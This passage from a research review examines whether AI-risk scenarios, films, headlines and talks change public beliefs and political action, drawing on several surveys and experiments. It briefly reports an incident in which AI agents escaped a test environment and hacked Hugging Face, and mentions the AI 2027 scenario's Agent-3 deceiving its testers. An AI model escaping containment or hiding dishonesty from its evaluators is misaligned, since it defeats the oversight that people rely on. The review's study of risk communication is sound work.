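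The fear of being dismissed has a real basis, because many people hear "we are very uncertain" as "this probably won't happen", when the team meant that it could happen sooner or later than the story shows. A reader of the January clarification suggested that the team use a fixed phrase for each level of probability, as intelligence analysts have tried to do. That would help careful readers, but headline writers might not keep the phrases.

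### Will the public name AI as the most important problem?

Before the films had reached their audiences, the authors forecast that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI as the most important problem in Gallup's poll in 2027. One reason they gave was that AI's most alarming abilities would be secret, which now looks weaker because companies have disclosed many such results themselves. Another was that the poll is hard to move, and that still applies. People answer in their own words and usually name one or two problems, so somebody can be seriously worried about AI and still reply "the cost of living".

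Four per cent of American adults is about 10 million people, close to the number of views the 80,000 Hours film had by March 2026. The similarity is a coincidence, since the film's audience was worldwide and included many people who left within minutes. Still, the comparison shows that the poll is a demanding test, because a film can reach a very large audience without making AI the first problem that many viewers mention.

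A single month's poll will not settle the prediction unless the result is far from 4 per cent. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults, so 4 per cent is about 40 people, and a poll could easily show 3 or 5 per cent by chance. An average over all of 2027 would be a much better test.

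## Do scenarios and warnings change what non-specialists believe and do?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of *AI 2027*, or of the film about it, on non-specialists. In such a test, researchers would randomly assign people to read either the scenario or something unrelated, then ask both groups the same questions immediately afterwards and again some months later. Researchers have studied similar messages, including news headlines, articles, a public talk and campaign slogans. Most of these are much shorter than *AI 2027* and tell no story, so the results are only weak evidence of its effects.

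The missing test would not have to be very large. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with two groups needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. For a small effect of 0.25, that is 256 people per group, or about 510 if half don't answer the follow-up survey. A third group could read the same forecasts as a plain list of dates and probabilities, which would show whether the story itself made any difference.

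The closest experiment on this question used AI experts, who are a poor guide to how the public would react. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), each expert read one of four passages chosen at random: an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a summary of alignment worries by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, or a *WIRED* article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. The passages differ in author, subject and style, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of describing the future as a vivid scenario.

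### How far do headlines move people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To make the headlines read alike, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*.

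Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. If the complaint is right, people who read the headlines about existential risk should worry less about present harms. The table shows how their answers differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons they made, because with many comparisons some differences will look meaningful by chance.

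| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause a catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause a catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
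| Present harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Present harms are likely | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in the second. The headlines did make people take catastrophe more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is a small change, but participants read only five headlines. Those who read the existential headlines still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

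The clearest effect appeared in answers to an ambiguous question about how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader might give a higher answer because they now expect a catastrophe, or only because they now think one is possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

### Readers and listeners compared with themselves

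Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people longer texts. They mainly wanted to know whether human-like descriptions of AI, such as saying that a model "thinks", affect readers. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave most of them neutral articles in one of two wordings. To check that one sitting could change anyone's mind at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. After excluding people who failed a comprehension test, they had 97 people in this group.

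These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, and they lost some confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the results are if people's views changed than if they did not. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, but it doesn't measure how much views changed. The evidence on safety testing is also weaker than its Bayes factor suggests, because people answered different questions on that subject before and after reading.

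Readers of the packet did not change their minds about whether AI would replace human workers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their beliefs about whether people might lose control of AI, the central fear in *AI 2027*. Here too, the questions differed before and after reading, which makes a real change harder to detect. The researchers also judged the packet only by comparing its readers' answers before and after, although the 718 people who read the neutral articles could have served as a comparison group.

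In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the wording of the neutral articles made little or no difference to readers' views on almost every question. The results suggest that *AI 2027*, which describes its AIs in human terms throughout, may persuade readers more through its content than through that language, though nobody in the experiment read a story in which an AI deceives its makers. Readers of the doomsday articles did later describe a chatbot in slightly more human terms. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which most statisticians would consider weak.

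*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

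Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The paper's summary gives more prominence to the median, which rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

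| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. Their confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale after about an hour on the subject. However, the researchers asked people about their prior knowledge only after the talk. People who found the talk surprising may have been more likely to say they had known little beforehand, which would make the pattern in the table look stronger than it was.

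The people in this audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about the risk was 5 per cent. Some listeners may also have felt they should give a higher number after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey all left with their views unchanged, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and the two men did not survey the audience again later, so the rise may not have lasted.

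Estimates rose at Harvard even though Kestin had raised counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports a different result from a survey by AI Impacts, the think tank Kokotajlo once worked for. This summary is machine-written, so it needs some caution. About 570 people read arguments about AI risk. When counterarguments were included, more people lowered their estimate of the danger than raised it. Without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by only 1.3 per cent. The estimates also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, which suggests that many had no firm number in mind.

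If AI 2027 works in the same way, a film that leaves out the critics will seem more persuasive than the same film followed by a debate, so a fair study would need to test both versions.

### Does a vivid story make the danger feel closer?

A person can believe a danger is real and still feel it has nothing to do with them. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments on this feeling of distance, one about satellites and one about science funding. Participants worked with an AI system to build a simulation of the future around their own lives. The AI mostly supplied the scenario's structure and physical details, while the participants supplied the emotions and the first-person view.

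In two experiments, the simulation made the risks feel closer than a short scenario written by an expert did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with writing about an unrelated topic, it made them feel closer by 0.80 and 0.90. Subtracting the first pair of figures from the second suggests that the expert's scenario, which was the same for everyone, also made the risks feel closer, by about 0.4 to 0.5. This is some of the best available evidence that a written scenario can give readers the understanding "on a gut level" that Lifland said the *AI 2027* team hoped for.

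The effect on people's attitudes to policy was less reliable. The researchers point out that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite issue over two years, and that political ideology explained more of people's views on science funding. People may be harder to persuade on a subject they already have opinions about, which would also fit the Harvard results. AI was a fairly unfamiliar political issue when AI 2027 appeared, but it is becoming more familiar with each year of news coverage.

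Some participants also disputed their simulations. One thought a 14-month wait for a cancer specialist was unrealistic. Others accepted that waits could be that long but did not believe that cuts to science funding would cause them. In the experiments on the conjunction fallacy, a causal link made a story seem more probable, but here a link that people did not believe gave them a reason to reject the conclusion. A reader of *AI 2027* who doubts that spies could steal Agent-2 in two hours may dismiss the rest of the story, although the argument for the "race" ending does not depend on the theft.

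Film may add emotion to a story that someone already knows. One commenter on Chana and Aric's announcement of the 80,000 Hours video channel had read *AI 2027* and reported feeling much more when watching the film. This is one person's report about feelings rather than beliefs, and the commenter was already interested enough to have read the scenario.

### Which warnings do people find convincing?

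Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

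This method is good at ranking messages, but it cannot show that any of them fails, because one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had alarmed everybody. The researchers also asked which messages would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but did not observe whether anybody did so. A slogan is also a poor substitute for a scenario, which is meant to supply the steps that a slogan leaves out. The team had an interest in the question because it aimed to find ways to mobilise the public. One member works for the Centre for Future Generations, which published five AI scenarios.

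The ranking is consistent with other evidence that people accept the danger without putting it first. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 per cent disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Climate change came up especially often. It is easy to agree that a danger matters when the survey has already named it. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries and found that people asked to name important problems without prompting ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

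In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not distract people from AI's present harms. This makes sense because most people already put present harms first, and a few headlines were not enough to change that order.

A real event may persuade people more than a prediction does. The consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to argue that catastrophe was possible. It convinced many of the liberals but not the conservatives.

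Between the two rounds, the full extent of an incident became public in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The consultancy reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

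Engagious gives no figures and had no control group. Between the rounds, it also cut a weak argument that AI makes people less intelligent from the script and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The explanation is still plausible, because people tend to expect what they can easily picture, and before the summer of 2026 most examples of an AI escaping its makers came from films. The incident is also evidence that an AI can break out of a test environment, though not that an AI would try to kill people.

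When AI 2027 came out, readers had no such event to compare it with. Readers now may find the middle chapters more believable, so an experiment on them would not show how it affected people in 2025.

In the first round of focus groups, participants supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including government safety tests and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This raises doubts about how much belief in catastrophe matters. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men objected, as Vance had, that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

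### Did a nuclear war film succeed where AI warnings have not?

*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, is the obvious precedent for a frightening story about a future catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that made the public care more about an issue and act on it, which seems to conflict with their advice. They answer that nuclear war was already a concrete danger to people in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody has a comparable memory of an AI takeover.

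This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the fact, and a single film can't confirm it. The two cases also differ in other ways. Viewers in 1983 already knew which weapons the film was about, who controlled them and what a treaty to limit them might look like. Worried viewers could also join an anti-nuclear movement that was already decades old. A person who watched a film about *AI 2027* in 2025 had half an hour to learn what the danger was and what anyone could do about it.

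If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, AI warnings should become more effective as people experience AI going wrong. The focus groups' reaction to the Hugging Face incident fits this prediction, though that incident was far milder than the bombing of a city.

### Does concern turn into action?

People can change their minds about AI without changing what they do with it. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this with parents of teenagers. In the first, 993 American parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks. About half also read that students who had used GPT for a semester scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a later reasoning test taken without it. The parents then said how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Real money was involved,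 and the rules made it in their interest to answer honestly.

Parents who read the warning became more pessimistic about AI's effect on students' abilities, by 0.43 standard deviations, and on average they now thought that AI did harm. But they were willing to pay about as much for the subscription as the other parents. Parents did offer about $11 more when they imagined that 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI than when they imagined 20 per cent.

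The same warning increased support for a collective rule. Of the parents who read it, 57 per cent said they would prefer no student to be able to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of those who did not. These answers are consistent, because a parent may think that every child would be better off without AI and still not want their own child to be the only one without it. The companies in *AI 2027* are in a similar position, since OpenBrain's committee fears what will happen if only OpenBrain stops.

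In a later experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues added a summary of a policy report that drew on much more research. This stronger warning did reduce what parents would pay, so information can affect private choices if there is enough of it. Parents still offered more when they thought more teenagers used AI.

The danger in these experiments was poorer learning, which is much less serious than human extinction, and a subscription is a small purchase. But the results suggest that support for a treaty or a safety law would be a better sign that a scenario had changed readers' views than a drop in their own use of AI. Someone who reads AI 2027 and keeps using ChatGPT every day may still have taken the scenario seriously, since one person giving up a chatbot would do nothing to stop an arms race.

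Even that support does not show that people will act. Hoes and Gilardi invited some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article gives results only for beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several well-publicised warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and do not reliably predict lasting political activity.

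The *AI 2027* film brought its channel about 197,000 new subscribers, or roughly two for every hundred views, according to 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that made it. About 4 per cent of the film's traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1 per cent for the channel's next film, partly because people shared it in group chats. Subscribing and sharing take a few seconds, so they show little more than interest. The important result for a careers charity would be people changing jobs because of the film, which these counts do not measure. The producers say they want viewers to do something with what they have learned but are not sure what.

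Other causes have the same difficulty. A commenter from ACE, a group that reviews ways to help animals, told the producers that there are many animal welfare documentaries and that some funders want more. The commenter knew of no clear evidence that such films help animals cost-effectively.

### When does fear lead people to look away?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, which the researchers think makes the events of *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Few people would guess that something that doubles every four months becomes 512 times as large in three years. Finally, people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The researchers admit that they are applying general theories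 and have no direct experimental evidence that these effects occur with AI.

They give the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message likely to trigger the defensive reaction. Soares presented a book with almost exactly that title at Harvard, where 60 per cent of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. So the message does not always make people defensive, although people who find the subject unbearable probably did not attend.

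Experiments with paid volunteers have a similar limitation. Hou and colleagues' participants had to read the whole Doomsday packet and answer questions about it to be included in the results. Outside an experiment, people who dislike a frightening article can stop reading. The headline study and the packet study therefore show how people respond to a warning they have read, but not how many would choose to read it. A realistic test of *AI 2027* would have to let people stop at any point and record when they did.

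Psychologists who study health warnings often distinguish the size of a threat from people's belief that they can do something about it. In this view, a frightened smoker who believes a clinic can help may go to one, while a smoker who thinks it is too late may avoid the subject to feel better. AI 2027 may give readers little sense that they can act, because in both endings a committee of ten decides humanity's fate by a margin of two votes, and ordinary readers have no part in the decision.

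The Doomsday packet may have made this problem worse. Its readers became less confident that testing can make AI safe, and testing is one of the remedies campaigners propose most often. People who are more afraid but have less faith in the available remedies have less reason to demand them. Some loss of confidence may still be justified, since the tests in *AI 2027* fail to catch Agent-3's dishonesty.

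The script that worked best in Engagious's focus groups began with present concerns such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face incident and then to possible catastrophes, and ended with specific laws. Nobody has shown which of these parts mattered. Researchers could test this by giving some people only the race ending of *AI 2027* and others the same ending followed by a summary of *AI 2040: Plan A*, and then offering everyone the chance to write to a legislator.
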